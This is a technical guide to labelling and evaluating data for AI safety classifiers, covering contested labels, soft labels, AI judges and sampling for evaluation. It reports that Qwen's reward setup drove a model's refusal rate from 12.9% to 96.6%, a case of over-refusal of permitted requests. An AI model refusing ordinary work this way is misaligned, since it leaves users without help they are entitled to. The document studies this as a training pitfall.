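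**Experts** are worth paying for when an item requires knowledge that most people lack, whether it comes from experience or training. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) tested how models respond to questions involving disability. In one case, a model told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was cooked. Four annotators with experience of disability labelled 525 responses, two to each response, and a fifth person with experience of attacking AI models settled the 143 on which the two disagreed.

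The annotators called 17.5% of the responses harmful where they agreed. The fifth rater called 57 of the disputed responses harmful, which brought the overall rate to 23.6%. Discarding the disputed responses would therefore have hidden a good deal of harm. But agreement was lowest on pity and on erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), and experience attacking models doesn't obviously qualify someone to judge those. As with the psychiatrists, a tie-breaker may only add another opinion.

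When the training budget is small, cheap labels can be the better choice. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) priced a high-quality label at $1 and a weak one at $0.10. Across five question-answering tasks, buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, and buying only high-quality labels worked best above $1,024. Between those amounts, a mixture could work best.

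**AI judges** are the cheapest source of a second vote. The next table compares several ways of labelling the running example. It assumes raters and the AI judge have the usual error rates, and an expert errs on 10% of intermediate cases but never on clear ones. Errors are independent except in the last row, where the first rater's and the judge's errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group.

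| Votes on each item | Votes from raters | Votes from experts | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 100,000 | 0 | 3,900 |
| Two raters, then a third if they split | 205,982 | 0 | 2,187 |
| Two raters, then an expert if they split | 200,000 | 5,982 | 1,329 |
| A rater and an AI judge, then a second rater if they split | 105,982 | 0 | 2,187 |
| The same, with correlated errors | 102,991 | 0 | 3,043 |

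Using experts only to break ties is worthwhile, since 5,982 expert votes remove 858 more errors than the same number of ordinary votes. Replacing the second rater with an AI judge nearly halves the human work, but if the judge's errors are correlated with the human rater's, half of the improvement over a single rater disappears. The developer should measure that correlation on a random sample labelled by experts before relying on this scheme.

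An AI model can also label everything first, with people correcting only the labels that look suspicious. *ACT as Human* (2025) calls the human budget ideal when it equals the AI model's error rate. If the model mislabels 8% of items, people would check 8% of them, which is enough only if those are exactly the mislabeled ones. In the paper, GPT-4o reviewed the labels for suspicious ones and missed some errors. Adding a 10% buffer to the human budget nearly closed the resulting gap in the trained model's performance on four of six data sets and narrowed it on the other two.

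## How to train on contested items

More votes and better raters settle many contested items, but some stay split. The developer then has to decide what the model should learn from them. The five common treatments are using the majority label, training on the share of votes for each label (a *soft label*), modeling each rater separately, giving contested items their own class, and dropping them.

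### What each treatment does to the loss

Suppose six of ten raters call the Wi-Fi reply from earlier harmful and four call it acceptable. Training adjusts a classifier to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly its output fits the label. If the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of q, the usual loss is −ln q for an item labelled harmful and −ln(1 − q) for one labelled acceptable.

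| Treatment | Loss on this item | Where training pushes the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | −ln q | q = 1 |
| Soft label | −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q) | q = 0.6 |
| One output per rater | average of −ln qᵢ for the six who flagged it and −ln(1 − qᵢ) for the four who didn't | six outputs at 1, four at 0 |
| Own class | −ln(probability of "contested") | probability of "contested" = 1 |
| Drop | 0 | nowhere |

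If the classifier gives q = 0.9, training on the majority label produces a loss of only 0.11 and raises q further, while training on the soft label produces a loss of 0.98 and lowers q. The size of the gradient on the classifier's raw score equals the gap between q and the target, so the soft label's gradient is three times as large (0.3 against 0.1) and points in the opposite direction.

If all ten per-rater outputs had to be equal, their average loss would equal the soft-label loss, so separate outputs help only if they capture which raters flag which kinds of item.

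Soft labels don't require ten votes per item. If 1,000 items like this one each got a single vote from a random rater, about 600 would be labeled "harmful" and 400 "acceptable", and the average loss would follow the same formula. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares these two ways of supplying the same votes and describes differences in the solutions that training reaches, so they may not be fully interchangeable in practice.

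### Soft labels

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels. When experts keep disagreeing because a concept is ambiguous, the share of votes is a better estimate of the right probability than any single vote. This doesn't hold when the disagreement comes from rater error. If four of the ten raters missed a sentence in the Wi-Fi reply, the right target is 1, and a soft label of 0.6 trains the classifier to repeat their mistake.

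At least one deployed safety classifier was trained on soft labels. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (*Bielik Guard*, 2026) trained it on 6,885 Polish texts, each rated by an average of seven or eight volunteers. The target for each category of harm was the share of volunteers who chose it. The researchers didn't compare soft labels with majority labels, so their results can't show whether soft labels helped.

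Their test also uses mismatched thresholds, which is an easy mistake to copy by accident. It counts a text as hateful if at least 60% of volunteers said so, but the classifier flags anything it scores above 0.5. If four of seven volunteers call a text hateful, its training target is 0.57. A classifier that had learned that target perfectly would flag the text, and the test would count this as an error.

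*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) compared three treatments by training the same small language model on each type of target. It used posts that three crowdworkers had each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal.

| Training target | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hate/offensive disputes |
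|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| One output per rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

They conclude that no training method solves the problem of disputed posts and that developers have to fix the labelling instead. They may be right, but accuracy is a poor test of this because it measures agreement with the majority of three votes. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. Among panels of three that split on the post, only 60% would have a majority for "hateful". Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly could be no more than 60% accurate on posts like this, which isn't far above what these models scored. The soft labels did make the model less confident when it was wrong.

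Soft labels can also make a model less confident when it is right. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism in Arabic comments, soft labels brought predictions closer to the raters on contested comments but further away on unanimous ones. The models also marked more comments as contested than the raters did. We would expect both results if soft labels had moved all the predictions towards the middle of the scale. That would do more harm than good for the developer in the running example, because 90% of the exchanges are clear.

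### Recalibrating instead of retraining

Retraining may be unnecessary if the main problem with majority labels is overconfidence. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,553 Instagram comments, each rated by five people as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. All five raters chose the same severity for only 4.1% of comments.

They trained two versions of one model, which differed only in whether they learned from majority labels or from vote shares. They then adjusted the outputs of the finished models. The simplest adjustment, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw scores z by one number T:

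p(label k) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T).

With two labels, a temperature of 2 lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.75 without changing which label scores highest. With three labels, a more flexible adjustment computes each new score from all three old ones, using 12 fitted numbers.

The table shows how far the predictions were from the raters' actual votes, using the Brier score, which is based on squared differences. A perfect match would score zero, but five votes are only a small sample of opinion, so Bisharat and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score 0.069. The last column shows how much of the distance to that floor each version covers. (The 62% is calculated from their scores.)

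| Version | Brier score | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority labels, no adjustment | 0.294 | 0% |
| Majority labels, temperature scaling | 0.182 | 50% |
| Majority labels, flexible map fitted to majority labels | 0.164 | 58% |
| Majority labels, 12-number map fitted to vote shares | 0.144 | 67% |
| Soft labels, no adjustment | 0.155 | 62% |
| Soft labels, 12-number map fitted to vote shares | 0.137 | 70% |

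Adjusting the old model with the map worked slightly better than retraining it on soft labels alone, and doing both added little. Bisharat and colleagues attribute only the last 3 percentage points of the improvement to retraining, but that figure depends on the order of the steps. If soft-label training comes first, it closes 62% of the gap and the map adds 8 points. The two methods mostly fix the same fault, so it makes sense to try the cheaper one first. The map worked almost as well when fitted to one vote per comment as to all five, so it should also suit developers who have followed the earlier advice to spread votes thinly.

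The result held only partly on two other sets of labels. On irony, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap, the map added nothing, and soft-label training brought the total to 67%. On abuse directed at chatbots, temperature scaling closed 27%, the map 22%, and soft-label training 32%, so most of the gap remained.

For safety work, it matters that the models fitted unanimous comments worst and that soft-label training gave no clear benefit on the severe comments after the adjustment. Brier scores were 0.32 to 0.34 for unanimous comments, against 0.06 to 0.07 for comments that split three to two. Unlike ordinary traffic, this set contains hardly any unanimous comments, which favours soft labels.

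Neither treatment produced a reliable detector of contested items. The model's uncertainty identified contested comments barely better than chance (a score of 0.54 versus 0.5), and *What Majority Labels Hide* reports a similar failure. A developer shouldn't assume that an output near 0.6 means people would split six to four.

### Modelling each rater

In the comparison by Muhumuza and colleagues, the per-rater model had a shared network with 106 outputs, one for each person who had labelled at least 50 training posts. Each vote trained only the output of the person who cast it. To classify a new post, the model averaged all 106 outputs.

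Averaging the 106 learned opinions discards most of what makes the method distinctive. On disputed posts with a majority for "offensive", accuracy fell from 45% with majority labels to 25% with averaging. The same caution about the three-vote majority applies, but there is little reason to learn 106 opinions and then report their average, because training on soft labels targets the same average and is much simpler.

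Separate outputs are more useful if the developer wants to know who would object. In the DICES conversation about "the lynching tree", 36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called the reply unsafe. The soft label for the whole panel is 59%, which matches neither group's rate. Similarly, Bisharat and colleagues found that training on vote shares about irony improved the fit to both men's and women's votes but left the gap between the two fits unchanged, since a shared model gives one answer per comment.

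A per-rater model can keep raters' differing answers separate, and jury learning lets the developer decide how much weight each group gets. But these methods require a record of who cast each vote, many votes from each person, and demographic details if the developer wants to weight groups. Someone also has to choose the weights and defend them.

### Giving contested items their own class

A third class lets a developer postpone the decision. The four actions in He and colleagues' study were a version of this in which people chose the intermediate labels. Qwen (2025), the AI group at Alibaba, builds the "controversial" class for its Qwen3Guard classifiers automatically:

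1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train a strict model and a loose model on A, using different ratios of safe to unsafe examples.
3. Have both models label B. Where they conflict, relabel the item "controversial".
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

A larger model then helps to correct the labels.

If a model gives an item a 60% chance of being unsafe, the odds are 1.5 to 1. Doubling the number of safe training examples roughly halves those odds to 0.75 to 1, a 43% chance, so the verdict changes to safe. If the strict model doubles the original odds and the loose model halves them, this method selects items whose original probability of being unsafe was between one third and two thirds, because the two models disagree on them.

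"Controversial" therefore means close to the classifier's decision boundary. The label doesn't necessarily mean that people disagree, because the procedure doesn't use raters' votes. An item that divides people won't get the label if the classifier is confident about it.

Qwen also contradicts itself about how to make a model strict. It first states that doubling the safe examples makes a model more permissive, as the arithmetic suggests, but then states that the strict model was trained on extra safe examples and the permissive one on extra unsafe examples. The second statement is probably the mistake. Anyone copying the method should check which way each model leans before using its labels.

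Qwen tested the new "controversial" class on its 4-billion-parameter model. Strict mode counts controversial items as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. The table gives F1 scores and averages calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Without the class | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Prompts* | | | |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
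| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.0 | 99.5 | 96.9 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| WildGuardTest | 87.7 | 88.5 | 84.5 |
| Average | 85.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| *Responses* | | | |
| HarmBench | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.9 |
| SafeRLHF | 67.9 | 70.0 | 63.2 |
| BeaverTails | 86.0 | 86.6 | 84.8 |
| XSTest | 93.7 | 91.6 | 93.7 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
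| WildGuardTest | 76.8 | 78.8 | 77.3 |
| Think | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |
| Average | 82.2 | 83.1 | 81.1 |

On prompts, the class doesn't help on average in either mode, but it helps a lot if the developer can choose the mode that suits the policy. Loose mode gains about ten points on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, which have permissive labels, and strict mode gains nearly five on Aegis. On responses, strict mode gains one point on average, mostly from Think, a test of models' reasoning and answers.

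Qwen's headline averages use whichever mode scored better on each benchmark, which inflates them. For the largest model (8 billion parameters), the published average on English prompts is 90.0. With one fixed mode, it would be 86.2 (strict) or 86.3 (loose). Both are below the 87.0 scored by PolyGuard-Qwen, a rival with only one mode. A developer could choose a mode to match its policy, but would have to choose before seeing the test scores.

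Qwen also didn't test the two-class model with a separate cut-off for each benchmark, so we can't tell whether the extra class did anything that adjusting the cut-off wouldn't.

Anyone who uses a classifier with a "controversial" class still has to decide whether to count those answers as safe or unsafe. Qwen used its own classifier to reward another model for safe answers, and at first counted controversial answers as failures. The model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a second reward, which penalized both unsafe answers and refusals and also favoured helpful answers, the refusal rate was 5.3%. The two rewards differed in several ways, so we can't attribute the whole difference in refusals to how controversial answers were counted.

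*DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test for a "borderline" class. An AI model, GLM-5.1, relabels items from public safety datasets. If its label conflicts with the original, the model labels the item three more times. If all three runs agree, an expert checks the new label. If they split two to one, the item goes into the borderline class, which makes up 5.5% of the final 811,897 items.

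This mostly detects inconsistency in GLM-5.1's own labels. It also misses many items with unstable labels, because three runs are too few to catch them reliably. GLM-5.1 can also easily give the same label on every run to an item that people disagree about.

The borderline items seemed useful for deciding which training items should include written reasoning. The team trained classifiers with different amounts of reasoning in the data, but had them output only labels in use. Average F1 was 0.856 with no reasoning and 0.828 with reasoning for every item. It was 0.860 when all the borderline items and half of the rest had reasoning, and 0.840 when half of all items had it regardless of type. No test removed the borderline class itself, so its own contribution is unknown.

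### Dropping answers when judges disagree

The remaining option is to leave contested items out of training. *Judging the Judges*, the 2026 paper on AI judges, does this in reinforcement learning with a method called RaRE. The model writes several answers to each question, and two AI judges rate each answer against a rubric. Training then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely, but an answer has no effect on the update if the judges' ratings of it differ too much.

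For each answer, RaRE calculates

d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / (L − 1),

where L is the top of a rating scale that starts at 1. If d is above a threshold τ, RaRE replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it keeps for the same question. Training then uses each answer's *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the judges give a fourth answer 3 and 9 out of 10. The fourth answer's d is 6/9, or 0.67, which is above the threshold of 0.30, so its reward becomes 0.5, the average of the other three. The group's average is then also 0.5, so the fourth answer's advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

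In the main test, a small Qwen model was trained on medical questions and scored on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics. Training on a plain average of ratings from Gemini and DeepSeek judges gave a score of 0.307. Dropping the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised it to 0.347. The other experiments used science questions, so none of the experiments tested a safety policy.

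The gain is also less certain than it looks. DeepSeek as the only judge gave 0.338, so much of the improvement came from undoing the harm of averaging in a weaker judge. When an AI grader from another model family regraded the answers, the version with dropping scored 0.322 and DeepSeek alone scored 0.332. In the cleanest test of dropping, one judge supplied all the rewards and a second only helped decide which answers to remove. The score rose from 0.339 to 0.342.

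Chance may also affect the results. These judges gave whole-number ratings out of ten, so by the published formula, thresholds of 0.25 and 0.30 both remove answers on which the judges differ by three points or more. The two runs should have differed only by chance, yet they scored 0.301 and 0.330 on a 1,000-question subset. A run with a stricter threshold, which removed 14% of answers, scored 0.251, while a run that removed none scored 0.314.

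The best version of RaRE also gives more weight to the judge whose rating is more certain. It scored 0.364 and still ranked first under the independent grader. On the science questions, its advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Some of the removed answers show why dropping contested answers could be dangerous in safety training. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say that doctors should not. The model argued that overriding the child's refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini rated this answer 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek gave it 1.96. The rubric was clear and DeepSeek had applied it, but the mask discarded the answer, so the model wasn't penalized.

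The same pattern appeared in four extra runs with GPT-4o-mini and a newer DeepSeek model as judges, where GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating to 99.6% of the removed answers. The judges mostly differed in strictness, which a developer could try to correct by putting their ratings on a common scale before comparing them. The paper warns that the mask could remove cases in which only one judge flags a safety problem.

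### When dropping is safe

Dropping contested items works best when the disagreement is noise and the developer has plenty of similar items left. In the running example, if the two signals' errors are independent within each group, dropping every contested item removes 4,200 intermediate cases, or 42%. Of the 5,800 left, 900 have the wrong label, so the error rate falls from 30% to about 16%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, dropping removes only 2,100 intermediate cases, and the error rate among the rest is still about 25%.

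Dropping contested items is unsafe when they are all of one kind. If raters always split on explanations of security flaws, dropping the contested items removes that whole subject from the training data. The classifier then has to extrapolate to those explanations from plain hacking instructions and ordinary computer questions. The developer can check for this by counting the items under each policy clause and topic before and after dropping the contested ones.

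Older studies suggest including some ambiguous examples in training, but not too many. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) sorted training examples of offensive language by how well raters agreed. Adding mildly ambiguous examples to the unanimous ones raised F1 on the most ambiguous test items from 0.552 to 0.574, and training on the most ambiguous examples alone did worse. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) found that removing ambiguous images from a pedestrian detector's training set improved performance up to a point, but warned that removing too many could make the set unrepresentative.

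A result from Meta seems to suggest the opposite. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had a model classify each of 677 items six times and sorted the items by how often the model was right.

| Training items | Number | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 677 | 0.87 |
| All except those the model always got wrong | 601 | 0.86 |
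| Always right | 566 | 0.79 |
| Sometimes right, sometimes wrong | 61 | 0.88 |

The model learned as much from the 61 items on which it disagreed with itself as from the whole set, although the published group sizes don't quite add up. This is because the model can learn only from items with mixed results. If every attempt at an item earns the same reward, every advantage is zero.

This doesn't conflict with dropping disputed answers. Meta's items came with labels meant to match an expert standard, so the model's inconsistent answers showed that it had something to learn. But when two judges disagree about an answer, the reward may be wrong. A developer should keep items that the model answers inconsistently but experts can label reliably, and consider dropping only those for which nobody has a trustworthy label.

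It is less clear what to do with items that the model always gets wrong. Liu and colleagues at Meta argue that removing them helps, but in their own table F1 falls from 0.87 to 0.86. The DT-Guard team instead trained harder on them, which raised average F1 from 0.860 to 0.864. Both effects are tiny. Some of these items will be mislabelled, so it is worth having an expert check a sample before deciding whether to remove them or train harder on them.

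### Matching the treatment to the cause

The best way to train on a contested item depends mainly on which of the causes described earlier led to the disagreement. The pairings of cause and training method below follow from the loss functions and the evidence above, but nobody has tested them side by side on safety data.

| Why the signals disagree | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One signal is noisy | Majority of several runs or votes; drop what stays split | The item has a right answer, and a soft label would teach the noise |
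| Thresholds differ, and one policy applies | Label set by the policy's threshold | The classifier needs a definite line |
| Thresholds differ, and several policies apply | Own class, or a graded score | Each product can decide later which side the item falls on |
| The policy is unclear or conflicts with itself | Hold back until someone fixes the policy, then relabel | Any label now would teach an accident of who voted |
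| Context is missing | Add it; if the classifier won't see it in use either, soft label | The uncertainty will be just as real in use |
| One signal made a plain error | Corrected label | The item is often a valuable example |
| The policy accepts a range of views | Soft label, or one output per rater if groups matter | The split is the thing to learn |

The Wi-Fi reply initially belongs in the fourth row. A soft label of 0.6 would have preserved a conflict that the policy's owners later settled. Once they had settled it, the right label was "harmful", and the item became useful training data alongside the student's acceptable version.

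The sample of 200 contested items suggested earlier can show which cause of disagreement is most common for each of the most disputed clauses, and the developer can then treat each clause's items as a group. If two treatments seem equally reasonable, the developer can train a small classifier with each. It can then compare the classifiers on contested items that experts have settled and on clear cases, where soft labels are most likely to do damage.

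## How to divide an evaluation budget

A developer needs fresh labels to test a trained classifier. These labels are worth buying only if they make an estimate more certain, so the best way to split the budget depends on which estimate the developer needs.

Suppose a team wants to estimate one signal's error rate over all 100,000 exchanges in the running example and has the budget for 1,000 labels. We assume the labels come from experts who are always right, because single votes from fallible raters would make the signal look worse than it is.

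### Sampling the groups at different rates

In *stratified sampling*, the developer sorts items into groups before labelling, draws a random sample from each group, and combines the groups' results according to their share of all items. If W is a group's share, S is the standard deviation of the outcomes within it and n is its number of labels, then

variance of the combined estimate = Σ W²S²/n.

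For an error rate e, S is √(e(1 − e)). That gives 0.099 for the clear cases, where the signal is wrong 1% of the time, and 0.458 for the intermediate cases, where it is wrong 30% of the time.

One more label in a group reduces the variance by about W²S²/n². If a dollar spent on one group reduced the variance more than a dollar spent on another, the developer could gain by moving money between them. At the best split no such move helps, which happens when

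n is proportional to W × S/√c,

where c is the cost of one label in that group. With equal costs this is *Neyman allocation*, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

In the running example, W × S is 0.0895 for the clear cases and 0.0458 for the intermediate ones, so 66% of the labels go to the clear cases and 34% to the intermediate ones.

| Split of 1,000 labels | Clear cases | Intermediate cases | Standard error of the overall error rate |
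|---|---|---|---|
| Random, no groups | about 900 | about 100 | 0.61 points |
| Proportional to size | 900 | 100 | 0.55 points |
| Neyman | 661 | 339 | 0.43 points |
| Equal | 500 | 500 | 0.45 points |
| Mostly intermediate | 100 | 900 | 0.91 points |

Compared with proportional sampling, Neyman allocation cuts the variance by 39%. Proportional sampling would need about 1,630 labels to do as well.

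The intermediate cases should therefore get a third of the labels, which is more than three times their share of the cases. Spending nearly the whole budget on them would be worse than not grouping the cases at all, because there are nine times as many clear cases. The signal rarely errs on clear cases, but an error of one percentage point in the developer's estimate for them shifts the overall estimate by 0.9 points, while the same error for the intermediate cases shifts it by 0.1.

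An equal split is almost as good as the best one, so the exact split matters much less than avoiding the extremes. Labeling costs can matter more. If intermediate cases need a specialist who charges four times as much, the rule assigns them only 20% of the labels, but those labels use half the budget.

### Reweighting the results

With Neyman allocation, the developer would expect to find about 7 errors among the 661 clear cases and 102 among the 339 intermediate ones. Dividing the total by 1,000 gives an error rate of 10.8%, nearly three times the true 3.9%. The rate is too high because the sample overrepresents hard cases, not because the signal has got worse.

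Weighting each label by the number of exchanges it represents corrects this. Each clear label represents 90,000/661, or about 136 exchanges, and each intermediate label represents 10,000/339, or about 29. The weighted errors total about 900 for clear exchanges and 3,000 for intermediate ones, or 3,900 out of 100,000, which restores the 3.9% error rate.

The test set that Weng and colleagues used also needs weights, because half of its records were ambiguous, compared with about a tenth of the whole benchmark. They split it evenly because a random sample of 300 would have contained only about 30 ambiguous records. To estimate a judge's flip rate over the whole benchmark, a developer would have to count each clear record nine times as heavily as each ambiguous one. Weighting matters most when the groups' rates are far apart. In the running example, an equal split without weights would give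 an estimate of 15.5%.

### When the developer has to guess the standard deviations

Neyman's rule requires the standard deviation in each group, which the developer doesn't know before labelling. The groups usually come from a cheap score, which is sometimes wrong. If the score grouped 3,000 of the 10,000 intermediate exchanges with the clear ones, the weighted estimate would still be unbiased, but its standard error would rise from 0.43 to 0.51 points, even if the developer split the labels among those groups in the best way.

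In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested whether the standard deviations can be taken from an AI judge's confidence. They used data that people had already labelled in full, hid the labels, revealed only those that a method selected, and compared its estimate with the full result. One dataset had 1,000 answers from each of 19 question-answering systems, and people had judged whether each answer's cited evidence supported it. The budget was 250 labels per system.

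The researchers sorted the answers into ten groups by automatic score, then set each group's quota by how uncertain its scores looked instead of by its size. The mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) fell for 13 of the 19 systems, but the change ranged from a 49.5% decrease to a 71.7% increase.

For the system that gained most, people had given every answer in the five lowest-scoring groups the same label, so moving labels from those groups to others lost no information. The system that lost most had scores close to 1 in its top group, which implied that people's labels there would barely vary, so the group's quota fell from 25 labels to five. But people had accepted only 77% of the answers in that group. A safety team could make the same mistake by collecting too few labels in a group that its judge scores as almost certainly harmless.

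Making the judge's probabilities less extreme is a simple way to guard against error. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that softening them with a temperature of 2 reduced the error in 20 of 27 configurations, while sharpening them with a temperature of 0.5 increased it in 26.

A similar hedge worked for Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*. They had a smaller model answer each test question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and gave each group labels in proportion to

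group size × (√(p(1 − p)) + 0.75),

where p is the average share of the ten runs that gave the most common answer. The square root can't exceed 0.5, so no group gets more than 1.67 times as many labels per question as another. Even this mild tilt gave the same precision as random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels on four benchmarks.

On one of those benchmarks, proportional quotas gave an error that averaged 91% of the error from random sampling. The tilt gave 84%, and using the true standard deviations gave 83%. These figures are somewhat noisy, since the tilt beat the theoretical optimum at one budget. The benchmarks also had definite answers, which safety tests often lack.

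Another option is to label a pilot sample from each group and set the quotas from the results. If the true error rate on clear cases is 1%, a pilot of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no errors, so the developer shouldn't conclude from an error-free pilot that the standard deviation is zero. Adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict gives a safer estimate of the error rate, 1.9%. *TS-Neyman* (2026) goes further and updates the estimated standard deviations as labels arrive.

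Learning the quotas from the labels has a drawback, because the same labels decide where to sample and enter the estimate. In Liu, Zou and colleagues' tests, a cautious version that moved the pilot's quotas towards the score-based ones did better than score-based quotas alone for 17 of the 19 systems. But its nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time, and on human preference data it helped in one configuration out of eight. They recommend starting with score-based groups and quotas proportional to group size, and changing the quotas only when there is evidence that it helps. A developer who has measured error rates as different as 1% and 30% has that evidence.

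### Combining cheap verdicts with human labels

So far, the cheap scores have only decided where to put the human labels. *Prediction-powered inference* also uses them in the estimate. The developer runs an AI judge on every item and has people label a random sample. Then

estimate = λ × (judge's average over all items) + average over labelled items of (human label − λ × judge's verdict).

Here a verdict is 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable, and λ sets the weight given to the judge's verdicts. With λ at 0, the estimate uses only the human labels. With λ at 1, it is the share of items the judge calls harmful, plus a correction for the judge's average error. For any λ fixed in advance, the judge's two contributions cancel on average, so even a badly biased judge doesn't bias the estimate.

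Suppose the judge flags 8% of the 100,000 exchanges. The experts label a random 1,000 of them and find that the judge passed 12 harmful exchanges and flagged 27 harmless ones. With λ at 1, the correction is (12 − 27)/1,000, or −1.5 points, so the estimated rate of harm is 6.5%. The standard error is 0.62 points, compared with 0.78 from the human labels alone. Setting λ to about 0.65, the best value here, lowers the standard error to 0.55 points, roughly what 2,000 human labels would give without the judge.

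A judge helps much less when harm is rare. If 1% of exchanges are harmful, and the judge misses harmful exchanges that make up 0.2% of the total and wrongly flags another 3.7%, giving the judge full weight (λ = 1) raises the standard error from 0.31 to 0.61 points. The best λ, about 0.18, cuts the variance by only 13%. PPI++, a later version of the method, therefore tunes this weight, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. With few human labels, tuning adds noise.

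This kind of correction saves at most half the labels if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, according to a proof by Dorner and colleagues that Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) cite in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*. This is a problem for anyone testing a frontier model, because a more accurate judge may not exist.

Correction also helps less when items are already stratified by score. Without score-based groups, several forms of correction reduced the error by 4% to 38% in Liu, Zou and colleagues' preference data. After they sorted items into ten groups by score, even the best fixed linear correction reduced it by only a further 1.00% to 5.27% across all their main tests. Items in the same group have similar scores, so the scores explain little of the difference between them.

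More groups aren't always better. In one data set with four types of task, ten score groups per type made 40 groups. With 100 labels, 30 of those groups got only two labels each, and five score groups per type worked better.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the two methods. Its best allocation uses the standard deviation of the judge's errors in each group, not of the human labels, so a group with varied outcomes needs few human labels if the judge predicts those outcomes well. The extra saving from unequal quotas may be modest. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), the saving reached 12.9% when the judge explained 80% of the variation in one group and 10% in the other.

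*Active statistical inference* selects individual items to label instead of setting quotas for groups. An item's chance of selection is higher when the judge is less certain about it, and the developer divides the correction from each labelled item by that chance. This keeps the estimate unbiased but can make it unstable. An item with a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection represents 1,000 exchanges, so if the judge is wrong about it, that one label moves the estimate for all 100,000 by one percentage point.

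Liu, Liu and colleagues adapted a related method, item-by-item weighting from earlier work on active testing, to models that write free text, but it did no better than random sampling. In tests by Liu, Zou and colleagues, a more robust version of active inference beat random selection for 18 of the 19 systems. But it beat proportional sampling from score groups for only four of the systems, so proportional sampling, which is simpler, is a good place to start.

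### How the goal changes the split

To find out which of two classifiers is more accurate on the same exchanges, the developer should spend all 1,000 labels on exchanges where they disagree, because only those can show a difference. In the running example, there are 5,982 such exchanges if the two signals' errors are independent. The estimated difference in error rates then has a standard error of about 0.19 points, compared with 0.77 if the 1,000 exchanges are chosen at random. However, labelling only the disagreements won't show how accurate either classifier is.

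To compare two versions of a *model*, the developer needs to judge two replies to each prompt, because each version writes its own. Suppose exactly one of the two replies is acceptable for 0.2% of clear prompts and 20% of intermediate ones. If the two versions are about equally safe overall, the standard deviation of the difference in acceptability is about 0.045 for clear prompts and 0.447 for intermediate ones. Neyman allocation then assigns 53% of the labelled pairs to intermediate prompts, up from 34%.

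Neyman allocation assumes a fixed number of labels and can work badly if the developer wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Zhou and colleagues propose a method, SOLD, for deciding whether an update has improved a model, worsened it or made no important difference. It labels one prompt at a time and keeps the chance of a wrong decision below a chosen level whenever labelling stops.

SOLD works like a series of bets. A test starts with a wealth of 1, and each label multiplies that wealth by a factor that depends on how well the result fits the claim being tested. The test accepts the claim once the wealth reaches a set target (40, for a 5% chance of a wrong decision). Each bet must be small enough that no possible label could make the wealth negative.

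That restriction causes trouble with prompts the judge is confident about. If the judge gives a 99% probability that only the new version answers correctly, Neyman allocation rarely selects the prompt. But if the judge is wrong and only the old version is correct, the result falls almost 2 points below the prediction, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the method selects the prompt a tenth as often as random sampling would, it has to multiply that shortfall by ten. Every bet must be small enough that the multiplied shortfall wouldn't use up the wealth, so the wealth grows slowly even if the judge never makes such an error.

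SOLD avoids this by labelling each prompt at a rate at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. It needed fewer labels than the other methods in simulations and on two sets of questions with known answers. With Neyman allocation, a judge with 99.9% accuracy led to more labelling than one with 93.3%.

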